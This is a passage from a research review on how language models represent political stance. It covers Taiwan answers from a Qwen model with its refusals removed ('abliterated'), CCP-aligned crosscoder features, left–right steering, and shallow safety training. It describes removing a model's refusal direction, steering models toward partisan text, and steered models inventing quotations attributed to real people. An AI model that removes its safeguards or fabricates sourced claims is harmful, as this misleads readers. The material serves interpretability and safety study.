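The control pairs suggest instead that the direction may partly represent answering correctly, whatever the country. Subtracting it lowered the score on the controls, which covered Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, from +0.96 to +0.88, and to +0.76 at double strength. These drops are about as large as those on the new Taiwan pairs. Adding the direction raised the control score to +0.99. The direction probably also represents something specific to Taiwan, because the weaker subtraction lowered scores by 0.12 to 0.16 on the pairs that Ko had used to choose the setting.

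A four-sentence system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, had a far larger effect than either direction. Ko's prompt told the abliterated Qwen that its user was in Taiwan, that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state outside PRC jurisdiction, and that the model could explain Beijing's claims but not present them as fact. It also specified which script to use. The scores on the original pairs rose to +0.97 in Traditional characters, +0.95 in Simplified characters and +0.93 in English, and the script gap shrank to 0.02.

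The prompt supplies many of the answers, so this result mostly measures how well the model follows instructions. But the scores on 1989 also rose, from between +0.42 and +0.67 to between +0.82 and +0.90, although the prompt never mentions 1989. The model may have inferred a Taiwanese perspective from the prompt, much as it seems to infer one from Traditional characters. Ko expects a prompt asserting the opposite to work just as well, but didn't test one.

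### How much weight the comparison can bear

The most serious problem concerns Qwen, the only model whose position clearly changed. Ko used versions of both models that developers had compressed to about 2 bits per weight, and this compression may itself alter a model's answers. The abliterated Qwen differs from the original in 144 matrices, and it also stores 89 of these at higher precision. Some of the improvement might come from the extra precision rather than from removing the refusal direction. Testing an unedited Qwen with the same 89 matrices at higher precision would separate the two effects.

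Ko confirmed which matrices had changed but not how the developers computed the new values. The study also includes only one abliterated version of each model, so the contrast between Bolt and Qwen could reflect differences in the editing methods as well as in the models.

The score measures both knowledge and stance. One pair is about whether Taiwan's National Day is October 10 or October 1, while another is about who should decide Taiwan's future. A model that recovered suppressed facts would score higher even if its opinions stayed the same.

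The open answers are less reliable than the scores because human raters haven't yet coded them, and simple keyword rules are a poor substitute. When Ko applied the rules of two existing Taiwan benchmarks, 89 of the unedited Bolt's answers failed. An AI assistant, with no second rater, judged that 64 of these never asserted the PRC position and that many described it as Beijing's claim or denied it.

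Ko also has a political interest in the subject as a member of Taiwan's parliament, and acknowledges holding the ROC position in each pair. This affects which answers count as +1. It matters less for comparisons between scripts, or between edited and unedited models, because the statements and scoring are the same. Ko reports each pair's results under both wordings, so readers can set aside statements they consider slanted.

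### Features for official Chinese narratives

Ko's experiments show that a political position can remain after refusals are removed, but they don't show where in the model it is represented. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for the internal features that distinguish Qwen3-8B from Llama 3.1 8B. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the hidden states of two models with one set of features. In their version, 5% of the features could describe only Qwen, 5% only Llama, and the rest both. They trained it on ordinary web text and conversations, then searched for potentially concerning features, including the Chinese political features they expected from earlier work.

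Researchers found a feature exclusive to Qwen that controlled what they call alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). When asked about June 4, 1989, the unsteered model declined to answer. Subtracting the feature's direction made it describe protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties. Adding the direction made it defend the government's actions as a way to maintain social stability. Across 30 prompts, an AI judge rated the responses as more aligned with the Chinese government when the feature was added and less aligned when it was subtracted, and the text stayed coherent. The same steering had almost no effect in Llama.

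The ratings don't distinguish refusals from political positions, because the five-point scale puts a refusal in the middle. Subtracting the feature could therefore lower the rating just by ending refusals. An example about Hong Kong is more informative, since the unsteered model already answered, praising Beijing's policies. After a weak subtraction, it described limits on political pluralism and the prosecution of critics. On Taiwan, subtracting the feature barely changed an answer that already presented both sides, while adding it produced the familiar statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

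The feature may represent a sensitive topic more than a pro-government stance, since it was most active on text about human rights, dissent and the persecution of activists. That would fit Frank's account, in which detecting a sensitive topic triggers a trained way of responding. The results also weaken Frank's case that Qwen3-8B mixes this signal with its knowledge of history. Strongly reversing Frank's political direction made the same model describe Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, but subtracting the crosscoder feature produced an answer about Tiananmen. The comparison is tentative because the judge rated these answers for coherence, not accuracy.

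Jiralerspong and Bricken also found narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending abroad. When they added the Taiwan feature and asked "What's on your mind?", Qwen claimed to represent the Chinese government. Subtracting the narrow features had no interpretable effect, so the experiments show that these features can produce official narratives, but not that the model needs the features to produce them. The broad feature appeared in every crosscoder they trained, but the Taiwan feature appeared in two of three runs of the main version and in none of the versions that reserved fewer features for each model.

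Jiralerspong and Bricken found another broad feature of this kind in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. That model has the same base model as Qwen3-8B but different post-training, so the feature could have originated in pretraining. It could also have arisen twice, since both companies train their models under the same Chinese rules. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say which explanation is right.

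## Partisan lean: finding and removing a left–right direction

American partisanship is harder to study than Chinese censorship, but several groups have found directions in small open-weight models that separate left from right. Steering a model along these directions changes what it writes. There is much less evidence that removing such a direction removes the model's own partisan lean.

### Legislators' ideology in attention heads

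Political scientists place members of the US Congress on a scale called DW-NOMINATE, which they compute from roll-call votes. Members who vote alike get similar scores, from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) tested whether three chat models with 7 billion parameters represent this scale. They wrote one prompt for each member of the 2019–2021 Congress and one for the president, 552 in all. Each prompt asked for a statement by the politician and ended just before the statement would begin.

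The researchers trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head, which meant 1,024 probes for Llama 2 7B, and tested the probes on other politicians. In each model, the probe on the best head ranked these politicians in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Probes trained on shuffled scores reached about 0.15. Nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones, which suggests that the heads represent the scale along a straight line.

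Party alone accounts for most of a correlation of 0.85, which makes it less impressive than it sounds. A probe that detected only each politician's party and ordered the members of each party at random would reach 0.75 if the parties were equally large and every Republican scored higher than every Democrat.

The probes may also rely on what the models have learned about each politician, since the prompts contain little besides a name. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and two newer models, and added a task unrelated to politics, spelling each name backwards. The best heads still reached 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the original prompts. Much of the signal therefore comes from recognising the politician.

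Names can't explain all of Kim and colleagues' results. Their probes, trained only on politicians, also ranked 400 news outlets by political slant, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. But outlets have reputations too, so this shows only that the models place politicians and media on a similar scale. The steering experiments are better evidence because they tested the directions on text about issues.

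### Steering essays and questionnaires

Kim and colleagues had the models write 1,134 short essays on nine issues, including abortion, immigration and climate change. While the models wrote, the researchers added each probe's direction to the output of its head, in 16 to 96 heads at once. GPT-4o then rated how liberal or conservative each essay was. On a sample of essays, its ratings closely matched the average rating of ten people, some from each party and some from neither.

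Stronger steering to the right produced more conservative essays in all three models. With 64 or more heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and essay rating was 0.61 in Llama 2 and about 0.4 in the other two. Steering was most reliable for immigration and abortion and least reliable for topics such as free speech and trust in science, where opinions may vary less. Without steering, all three models leaned liberal.

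Editing more attention heads worked better, and each head has its own direction. These results show that researchers can shift a model's stance by editing many heads at once, but not that the model stores the stance compactly. Edits in the early and middle layers worked, while edits from the middle to the last layers had almost no effect.

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues used a similar method to shift answers on the Political Compass Test. They trained probes on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English and chose the 256 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose probes were most accurate, a quarter of the total. They steered each head along the difference between its average activations for the two kinds of text. The model's position moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the instructions.

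The English directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so the model's representation of left and right isn't limited to one language. But at the strength the researchers highlight, steering toward liberal answers in Turkish raised the average number of unusable replies from 0.6 to 33 out of 62, and steering toward conservative answers in Romanian raised it from 3 to 26. In English and Slovenian the average stayed below 2. The Turkish and Romanian shifts are hard to interpret because a compass score based on about half the questionnaire isn't comparable to one based on all of it.

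The most accurate probe in this experiment was at layer 30 of 32, but Kim and colleagues found that edits at that depth had almost no effect. Some of the 256 heads may therefore have contributed nothing to the shift, even though their probes predicted ideology well.

### A single partisan direction

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam looked for one direction in the residual stream instead of many directions in separate attention heads. Tam used 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. When asked to name the author's party from the text of one tweet, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right 64.4% of the time. Many tweets, such as Senator Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus", contain no sign of party.

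Probes on the hidden states did much better. Tam measured them by AUC, the chance that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, rose above 0.92 by layer 14 and changed little afterward. At layer 18 it was 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation, which scores only tweets that the probe didn't train on. Tam doesn't report a test on members whose tweets were all excluded from training, so part of the accuracy may come from recognising individual writers.

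Tam chose layer 18 for the interventions because the signal was stable there and many later layers could still respond to a change.

The difference of means at the same layer had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but a single dimension could produce it too. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, *h* = (*p* + *t*, *t*), where *p* is 1 for Republicans and −1 for Democrats, and *t* depends on the tweet's subject, varies widely and is unrelated to party. Party affects the hidden state along only one direction, so the two parties' averages differ only in the first number. The difference of means therefore scores each tweet as *p* + *t*, and variation in *t* obscures *p*. A probe can subtract the second number from the first and recover *p* exactly.

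The direction also seems to combine many narrower ones. Tam trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features, at most 64 of them active at once. Five of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party corresponded to recognisable talking points. One responded to Republican attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and another to Democratic tweets about voting rights. For each of these two features, the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly all came from one party.

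The partisan direction therefore partly tracks which subjects each party talks about. Tracking subjects is enough to identify the party of a tweet's author, and perhaps to steer a model's text, but it isn't the same as tracking which side the model takes when asked about an issue such as the minimum wage.

### What the interventions did to the text

Tam tested the direction on 150 openings of sentences about contested issues. Ablation removed the component along the direction at layer 18, and steering pushed the hidden state left or right by 15% to 30% of its length. Tam prints the results for five of the openings, summarised here:

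| Opening | Direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | be a step back for patients and doctors | give every American insurance | be a nightmare for taxpayers, according to a Republican congressman |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | help low-paid workers but might cost jobs | bring long-term benefits, according to the Economic Policy Institute | cost the average family $1,200 a year, according to the libertarian Cato Institute |
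| Repealing Obamacare would | cause a public health crisis | be reckless, according to Democrat Harry Reid | raise costs for the sick, with medical groups opposed |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a disaster for democracy, under a columnist's byline | a grave threat, according to Barack Obama | a power grab by Trump, though a larger court would be constitutional |
| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate | the progressive wing of his party and the working class | the radical left, though he is a moderate in Vermont |

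Tam reports that the model's position sometimes reversed, as it did on Medicare for All and the minimum wage. On other topics, such as Obamacare, the position stayed the same but the style and the authorities cited changed. The model also invented quotations and attributed them to real people, usually on the side Tam had pushed it toward. Tam considers these invented quotations the most worrying result, because readers are likely to believe a claim with a plausible source.

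Steering also changed the model's answers to some questions with no explicit political content. When Tam asked what the American Dream means today, the model wrote about the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates and the treatment of Black Americans when steered left, and produced an episode of a conservative radio show when steered right. Asked where to move, it recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and similar cities when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no partisan difference.

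These contrasts are too specific to be likely by chance, so the direction probably carries partisan content. But the experiment can't show how often steering works. Tam didn't test random or unrelated directions as controls, have the texts rated blind, or count how many of the 150 openings showed each pattern. Two of the five printed examples also don't fit the expected left–right pattern. Pushing the model in either direction led it to oppose repealing Obamacare, and pushing it left led it to oppose expanding the Supreme Court, which in 2020 was mainly a Republican position.

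The invented sources also need a control. One appeared after ablation, which wasn't meant to push the model toward either party, so some may result from any disturbance to the hidden state. Pushing the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction would show how many.

Blind scoring matters most for ablation, because the expected result is neutral text and raters have to judge small differences. Tam reports that the model's answer on expanding the Supreme Court leaned left after ablation, but the printed completion for an almost identical opening calls expansion a disaster for American democracy.

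### Why ablation left a lean

Removing the direction gave a neutral description of Bernie Sanders and a balanced answer on the minimum wage. It left a conservative answer on Medicare for All and a liberal one on Obamacare. Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true:

- The model may lean left because of its training text or the preferences of the people who rated its answers, and this lean may be spread throughout the weights. Removing one direction couldn't remove it.
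- Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, of which the probe found only the most prominent.
- Later layers may rebuild the signal after its removal at layer 18, a known weakness of ablating a single layer.

The first explanation doesn't fit the answer on Medicare for All, which leaned right.

The choice of direction offers a simpler explanation. In the toy example, the probe's direction is about (0.71, −0.71). Ablating it turns (*p* + *t*, *t*) into (*t* + *p*/2, *t* + *p*/2), so both numbers still contain half of the party signal and the two parties still have different averages. Ablating the difference of means leaves (0, *t*), which contains no party signal. The direction that best detects a concept can therefore be a poor choice for removing it, and the signal left behind would look exactly like a second partisan dimension. Tam's probe and difference of means had such different AUCs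 that they must point in clearly different directions, so this problem probably affected the experiment.

Setting the score to zero may also have overshot the neutral point. But a constant overshoot would push all answers the same way, and some of the remaining leans were to the left and others to the right.

Tam prints no completions from the unedited model for this experiment, so it is uncertain whether these leans existed before the edit. In Tam's separate comparison of base and post-trained models, the unedited version of this model described Medicare for All neutrally. If it would have done so here too, ablation created the conservative answer.

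A new set of probes could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would ablate the direction at layer 18 and train a new probe for party at that layer and at every later one:

- If the new probe succeeds at layer 18, the ablation was incomplete. Researchers could then equalise the averages of the two parties, as LEACE does, and repeat the test.
- If it fails at layer 18 but succeeds later, the later layers have rebuilt the signal.
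- If it fails everywhere and the model still takes the same side, the lean doesn't depend on a linear signal of party. This would support Tam's first explanation.

Researchers would also need to score pairs of opposing statements before and after the ablation, and compare the change with the effect of ablating suitable control directions.

### Several kinds of left and right

In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) use "ideological depth" to mean the robustness and complexity of a model's internal political representations. A single left–right axis would be a simple representation that fits many real positions badly. France's National Front, for example, was widely described as far right but supported left-leaning economic policies.

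Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, split the axis into four:

| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | equality | market |
| Diplomatic | globe | nation |
| Civil | liberty | authority |
| Society | progress | tradition |

They collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write about 10,000 statements about them, covering each side. Then they computed directions for each dimension in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes at the best layers distinguished left from right with an average accuracy of 92% to 96%, depending on the model. A difference of means reached 64% to 92% and came closest to the probes in the 8-billion-parameter models. Tam's much larger gap may therefore be partly due to the tweets, which are messier than generated statements.

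The four dimensions became more distinct deeper in the model. In Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality, a left-wing concept, and civil authority, a right-wing one, had a similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two concepts are mixed together in the early layers and that their method separates them in later ones. However, they found these directions with an unsupervised method that finds the largest variation among differences between paired statements. It was the least accurate of their three methods, so the early overlap might reflect style more than politics.

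Their test on unfamiliar material is more convincing. On questions from two public political quizzes, a probe trained on a single left–right axis lost accuracy, while the four specialised probes stayed accurate. The specialised probes should have had no such advantage if left and right were the same direction on every issue. A study that removes one left–right direction may therefore be removing a mixture of several, and may reduce the economic lean more than the social one, or the reverse.

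Hu and colleagues also steered Mistral 7B as it responded to a prompt about whether taxes on the rich should rise to provide for the poor. At each layer, they converted the hidden state into the words the model would produce if that layer were the last. Steering to the right made "negative" the top word in the later layers, but "subject" replaced it in the last two, as in "this is a subjective question". The researchers describe this as a guardrail that overrides the model's internal intention. The example suggests that a rule about whether to answer can act after a political direction has had its effect, although a word read from an intermediate layer isn't necessarily an opinion. An ablation that removed only the political direction could leave that rule in place.

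### Detecting bias and predicting votes

If a model used one ideology direction for all political tasks, pushing the model along that direction should affect all of them. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used Kim and colleagues' method to test this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In the first task, the models judged whether each of 240 statements leaned liberal or conservative. GPT-4o mini had written the statements in the voices of members of Congress.

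Steering had a strong effect on these judgments. When Zhang pushed Llama 2 to the left, it labelled most statements conservative, and when Zhang pushed it to the right, it labelled most of the same statements liberal. Zhang compares this to a person who moves along the political spectrum and finds that everyone else now seems to be on the other side. Qwen usually behaved the same way. Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite, and labelled more statements liberal after a push to the left. (The paper's stated coding of the labels would reverse every sign in its results, but Llama 3.1 differs from the other two either way.)

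Llama 3.1 may behave this way because a liberal direction makes the word "liberal" more likely without changing how the model assesses the statement. The prompt ends with "The statement is", so the next word is often the label itself.

In the second task, the models predicted whom a liberal or a conservative would most likely choose in an election between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. All three predicted Biden for liberals at every strength of the push. For conservatives, Llama 3.1's predictions shifted in the direction of the push, Qwen's barely changed, and Llama 2 predicted Biden more often when Zhang pushed it to the right. Zhang concludes that a model represents ideology in several partly separate structures, and that its vote predictions depend on more than the structure the probe found.

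However, the voting task may measure a model's knowledge of American elections rather than its own lean, because it gives the voter's ideology and asks what such a person would do. Researchers hope to find a stance direction whose removal leaves this knowledge intact. To test the model's own stance, Zhang would have to omit the voter's ideology and ask the model which candidate it prefers, varying the order of the names.

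A third task gives better evidence of a common direction. Zhang asked Llama 2 to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. Steering the model left added phrases such as "systemic oppression", while steering it right made the rewrites more conservative but also damaged the text. In GPT-5's judgments, the balance of the rewrites shifted with the steering in both directions.

The direction may extend beyond language. In a master's thesis also titled *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) added a direction learned from politicians' names to a model that generates images. The people and visual style in the pictures changed along stereotypical lines. Zhang takes this as a sign that models combine party, ideology and political imagery in a single dimension. This would explain why the direction influences so many kinds of output, and why it is an imprecise target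 for anyone who wants to remove only a stance.

### Does the axis extend beyond the United States?

Almost all of this research defines left and right by American parties. Nourji tested whether the same components represent European politics, using scores for 695 members of the 1999–2004 European Parliament that, like the American scores, come from roll-call votes. The best heads reached a rank correlation of 0.42 in Llama 2, 0.46 in Qwen 2.5 and 0.67 in Llama 3.1, far below the results for Congress. Members of Congress from the same years gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data doesn't explain the gap. Members of the European Parliament probably appear less often in the models' training text, and much of what exists about them isn't in English.

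The signal was weaker but came from mostly the same heads. Nourji ranked all heads by how well they predicted each group's scores, and the American and European rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. Rankings from spelling names backwards correlated with the political ones at only 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji concludes that the models partly share a structure for political ideology across the two legislatures.

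One weakness of the comparison is that the American and European prompts are almost identical, while the name task has a different form. Some heads may pass on any information about the person named in prompts worded like the political ones. A better control would keep the political prompt and train probes to predict something nonpolitical about the same people, such as their age.

Two probes can also use the same head but different directions within it. Nourji trained the European probes from scratch, so the results don't show whether an American left–right direction would put European politicians in the right order. Applying the American probes directly to European politicians would show this, and would also indicate whether removing the American direction is likely to affect a model's views on European politics.

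### Neurons for one topic and for many

Training offers another way to test how political topics are connected. Teaching a model to give right-leaning answers about crime often moves its answers about the economy to the right too. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the neurons behind this spillover, meaning units in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

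The researchers studied four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on six topics: crime, economy, gender, immigration, race and science. For each topic, they trained one version of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning ones, then selected the 5% of neurons whose activity differed most between the two. They called a neuron general if it was selected for all six topics, and topic-specific otherwise.

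About 4.35% of all neurons were general, meaning they were selected for every topic, and about 0.65% were topic-specific. The researchers chose the 5% total in advance, so these shares don't measure how much of a model is political. The overlap is more informative, because 87% of the neurons selected for a topic were the same for every topic. But the score doesn't account for how much a neuron's activity normally varies, so highly variable neurons might pass the cut-off after any kind of training. Comparing versions of the model trained on formal and casual answers would test this by showing whether the same neurons are selected.

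To test what the neurons do, the researchers copied their activity from a right-leaning version of the model into the original while it wrote. Copying the general neurons' activity moved the original model's answers to the right on all topics. The topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on their own topic, with small shifts on others. These results support the distinction between the two groups, although they can't show that the original model relies on these neurons.

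Zhang and colleagues then trained models on right-leaning answers again, but froze the weights and biases through which the general neurons affect the model. They report that this reduced spillover to other topics by about 20% on average without harming results on the trained topic. In Llama 3.1 8B, average spillover fell from 0.63 to 0.42 on their measure. This drop of 0.21 points seems to be the source of the 20%, but it is a third in relative terms. Freezing the same number of random neurons gave 0.69, so the choice of neurons mattered. But most of the general neurons are in the top layers, so a random set from those layers would have been a fairer comparison.

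Freezing the general neurons cut the spillover from training on crime by about half, but the spillover from training on science by only 8%. Raising the share of frozen neurons to 7.5% hardly changed the results, and raising it to 25% made them worse. About two-thirds of the spillover in Llama 3.1 8B remained, and it must have passed through weights that were still free to change. The general neurons therefore seem to be only one of the routes by which a stance spreads between topics.

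## What post-training changes and what it leaves in place

Zhang and colleagues shifted models' politics by training them on one-sided answers, but companies that build chat models usually want them to describe disputes without taking sides. In *The Neutral Mask* (June 2026, since revised), Tam concluded that post-training makes models neutral in this way by disconnecting partisan structure from their output without erasing it.

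### How the scores narrowed

Tam gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 sentence openings about political disputes, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. Tam then scored the hidden states at layer 18 along the partisan direction learned from congressional tweets, where positive scores indicate the Republican side.

| Partisan score | Base model | Post-trained model |
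|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The base model scored highest on "The Heritage Foundation promotes", which it continued in the voice of that conservative think tank, and lowest on "The ACLU fights for", which it continued as a member of the civil-liberties group. The post-trained model described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions.

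Without the Heritage Foundation prompt, the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, nearly three times the post-trained model's, so this outlier alone doesn't explain the narrowing. But it is unclear what the scores measure. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 with a standard deviation of 0.097, which puts the score for the Heritage Foundation prompt about 12 standard deviations above the Republican average. A score that extreme probably reflects more than party, such as the difference between a finished tweet and an unfinished sentence. The post-trained model's average is also higher than the Republican average, although Tam found the model's text neutral on every prompt.

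Tam also used a sparse autoencoder trained on the tweets to split the hidden states into features. The five talking-point features from *The Amplifying Mirror* were inactive in the post-trained model, but they were only sporadically active before post-training. In the base model, a feature for attacks on the Biden administration responded to the Heritage Foundation prompt, and one for social-justice advocacy responded to six prompts, including ones about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The overall change in features was much larger. The post-trained model used 244 distinct features across the 84 prompts, compared with 706 in the base model, and on an average prompt the two models shared only 18 of the 64 active features.

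### Where the offset of 0.169 comes from

A neutral model might be expected to score around zero, so Tam broke the post-trained model's average score into parts. The autoencoder approximates a hidden state *h* as a constant *b* plus its active features, each with a direction *d<sub>i</sub>* and an activity *z<sub>i</sub>*, and leaves an error *e*. The score along the partisan direction *w* is therefore

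*h* · *w* = *b* · *w* + Σ *z<sub>i</sub>*(*d<sub>i</sub>* · *w*) + *e* · *w*.

On average, the constant contributes 0.114, the features 0.041 and the error 0.013. About 34 features per prompt push toward the Republican side, by 0.232 in total, and about 30 push the other way, by 0.191. Nearly four-fifths of the features' net contribution comes from a single feature, with an average activity of 1.2 and an alignment of 0.027 with the partisan direction. The tweets that activate it most use numbered points, cited sources and formal language, and their subjects range from Hamas to fentanyl. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 that Tam examined. Tam concludes that the feature tracks a format that post-training encourages, not a policy position.

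That reading of the feature is plausible, but the feature accounts for less than a fifth of the offset. Tam attributes the much larger constant to the average position of congressional tweets. Unless Tam put the tweet scores on a different baseline, this doesn't fit the paper's other figures, because Democratic tweets average −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080, and the average of all tweets must lie between those values. The constant is also the same for both models, so it can't explain why the average rose from 0.101 to 0.169. The decomposition shows that the five talking-point features were inactive and so contributed nothing to the offset.

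### Is the partisan structure disconnected?

To test whether individual features affect what the models write, Tam steered both models along them on 12 prompts. Adding the feature for attacks on the Biden administration made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while adding a feature for progressive advocacy made it call them a moral imperative. The post-trained model described the programmes' aims with either feature added. Tam infers that post-training stopped these features from affecting the text.

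Tam also reports that steering shifted the partisan score by exactly the same amount in both models, and takes this to mean that the representations still respond. But as Tam notes, the shifts are equal because steering adds the same vector to every hidden state. Even a model with random weights would show the same shift.

The generated text is better evidence, but Tam prints few examples. The base model called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" both before and after it was steered toward progressive advocacy. Steering had some effect on the post-trained model. Adding the progressive feature led it to write that diversity programmes address "historical and systemic barriers" facing marginalised groups, while adding the other feature led it to write about respecting employees' differences.

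In *The Amplifying Mirror*, steering along the full partisan direction reversed the post-trained model's position on some issues, so post-training can't have cut the path completely. Tam accepts this and describes the model's neutrality as fragile. The size of the push may explain the different results. At the highest strength in the newer experiment, the talking-point features moved the score by at most 1.46, while the full direction moved it by 12. Tam included the full direction as a control but prints none of the resulting text. If that text was partisan, post-training may only have increased the steering needed to produce a lean. Researchers could check by increasing the push in both models until blind raters detect a lean.

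Supporting the claim that post-training left the structure intact also requires a probe trained on the base model's activations for the tweets. Researchers could then test whether each model's probe works on the other model. So far, the best evidence that the directions mean something similar in the base model is that steering along them changed its text in roughly the expected way.

### Whether the models were compared at the same kind of token

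Differences in how Tam collected the hidden states could also have narrowed the scores. Chat models usually receive prompts with markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's response begins. Tam doesn't report whether the prompts had these markers or which token the hidden states came from.

Tam probably used the chat format in the later study but not in the earlier one, *The Amplifying Mirror*. In the later study, the post-trained model responded to "Medicare for All would" by starting a new sentence that defined Medicare for All, as if replying to a message. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam's interventions on the same model produced text that continued the sentence, and one continuation contained a newspaper byline.

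If Tam then took the hidden state at the last token, the base model's scores came from words such as "would", "is" and "for", while the post-trained model's scores all came from the same marker. Hidden states at identical markers are probably similar whatever the question, so their scores could cluster even if post-training had not changed the model's partisanship. This would also help explain why the post-trained model used so few features, and why the formatting feature contributed most to the score on 83 of the 84 prompts.

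*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that chat-specific behaviour is often concentrated at these markers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's assessment of whether a text is harmful is much clearer at the markers that open its turn than in the text it has generated. A narrow spread of partisan scores at such a marker might reflect a common plan for how to respond, with the partisan information still present at the words themselves. Testing both models with and without the chat format, at the last word of the opening and at the final marker, would separate the effects of format and position from those of training.

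*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) removes general differences between two models in another way. The researchers trained a base model to reproduce the post-trained model's activations on harmless text, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. The Qwen2.5 models failed to match on prompts about topics sensitive in China, while the Llama 2 models differed less on those prompts than on the average harmless prompt. This suggests that post-training can add sensitivity to a political topic as well as suppress what the base model would have written. The researchers caution that the comparison can't show whether Qwen's developers intended the change.

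### Earlier evidence from toxicity and safety training

Tam presents the result as part of a pattern that researchers had already found in other areas. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2 medium, a small older model, learns to avoid toxic language. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

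In a feed-forward layer, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activity. Lee and colleagues found that some of these vectors promote insults and swear words. Direct preference optimization (DPO) cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed these vectors. Instead, it made small changes across the layers that moved the hidden states away from the values that activate the neurons adding them. Lee and colleagues called this a bypass and showed that reactivating the neurons brought the toxic language back.

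Later work found that these neurons explain only a small part of the effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, copied the activity of the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity from a DPO-trained model into the original. In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, about 3% of the reduction from DPO itself, which lowered the score to 0.241. In GPT-2 medium, the share was 24%. DPO had slightly changed the activity of neurons throughout the model. A little over half of them contributed less to toxicity than before and the rest contributed more, which left a net reduction. When the researchers copied the activity of four groups of neurons that contributed less, Llama's score fell to 0.278. That test leaves out the neurons that contributed more, so it doesn't fully reproduce what DPO does.

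A trained behaviour can depend on small changes to many weights and still be partly controllable through one direction in the hidden states. Subtracting a single toxicity direction at the last layer lowered Llama's score to 0.335, although the text became less fluent. Political neutrality could work the same way, and the five inactive features in *The Neutral Mask* may explain as little of it as the 256 toxic neurons explain of the change in toxicity.

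Safety training can also be shallow in that it changes the first few tokens of a response more than the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests. The two versions' next-token probabilities differed most at the first few tokens. Starting the base Llama 2's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share that were harmful from 69% to 2%. A model can learn in pretraining to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training may need to do little more than make that opening likely.

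A similar test for political neutrality would give the base Llama 3.1 8B the start of a balanced answer, such as "This is a complex topic with several perspectives." If the base model continues with text as balanced as the post-trained model's, much of the post-trained model's neutrality may depend on how its answers begin.

More recent research suggests that this shallowness isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training material in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe responses 2.7 times as strongly. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that models' internal recognition of harmful content becomes clearer as a response gets longer. A model can therefore continue a harmful text while representing it as harmful, much as Tam proposes that a model can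 represent partisanship without writing partisan text.

### Which stage of training sets the stance

Tam attributes the neutral text to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce responses that people prefer. But the experiment compares only the start and end of post-training, which usually also includes supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses.

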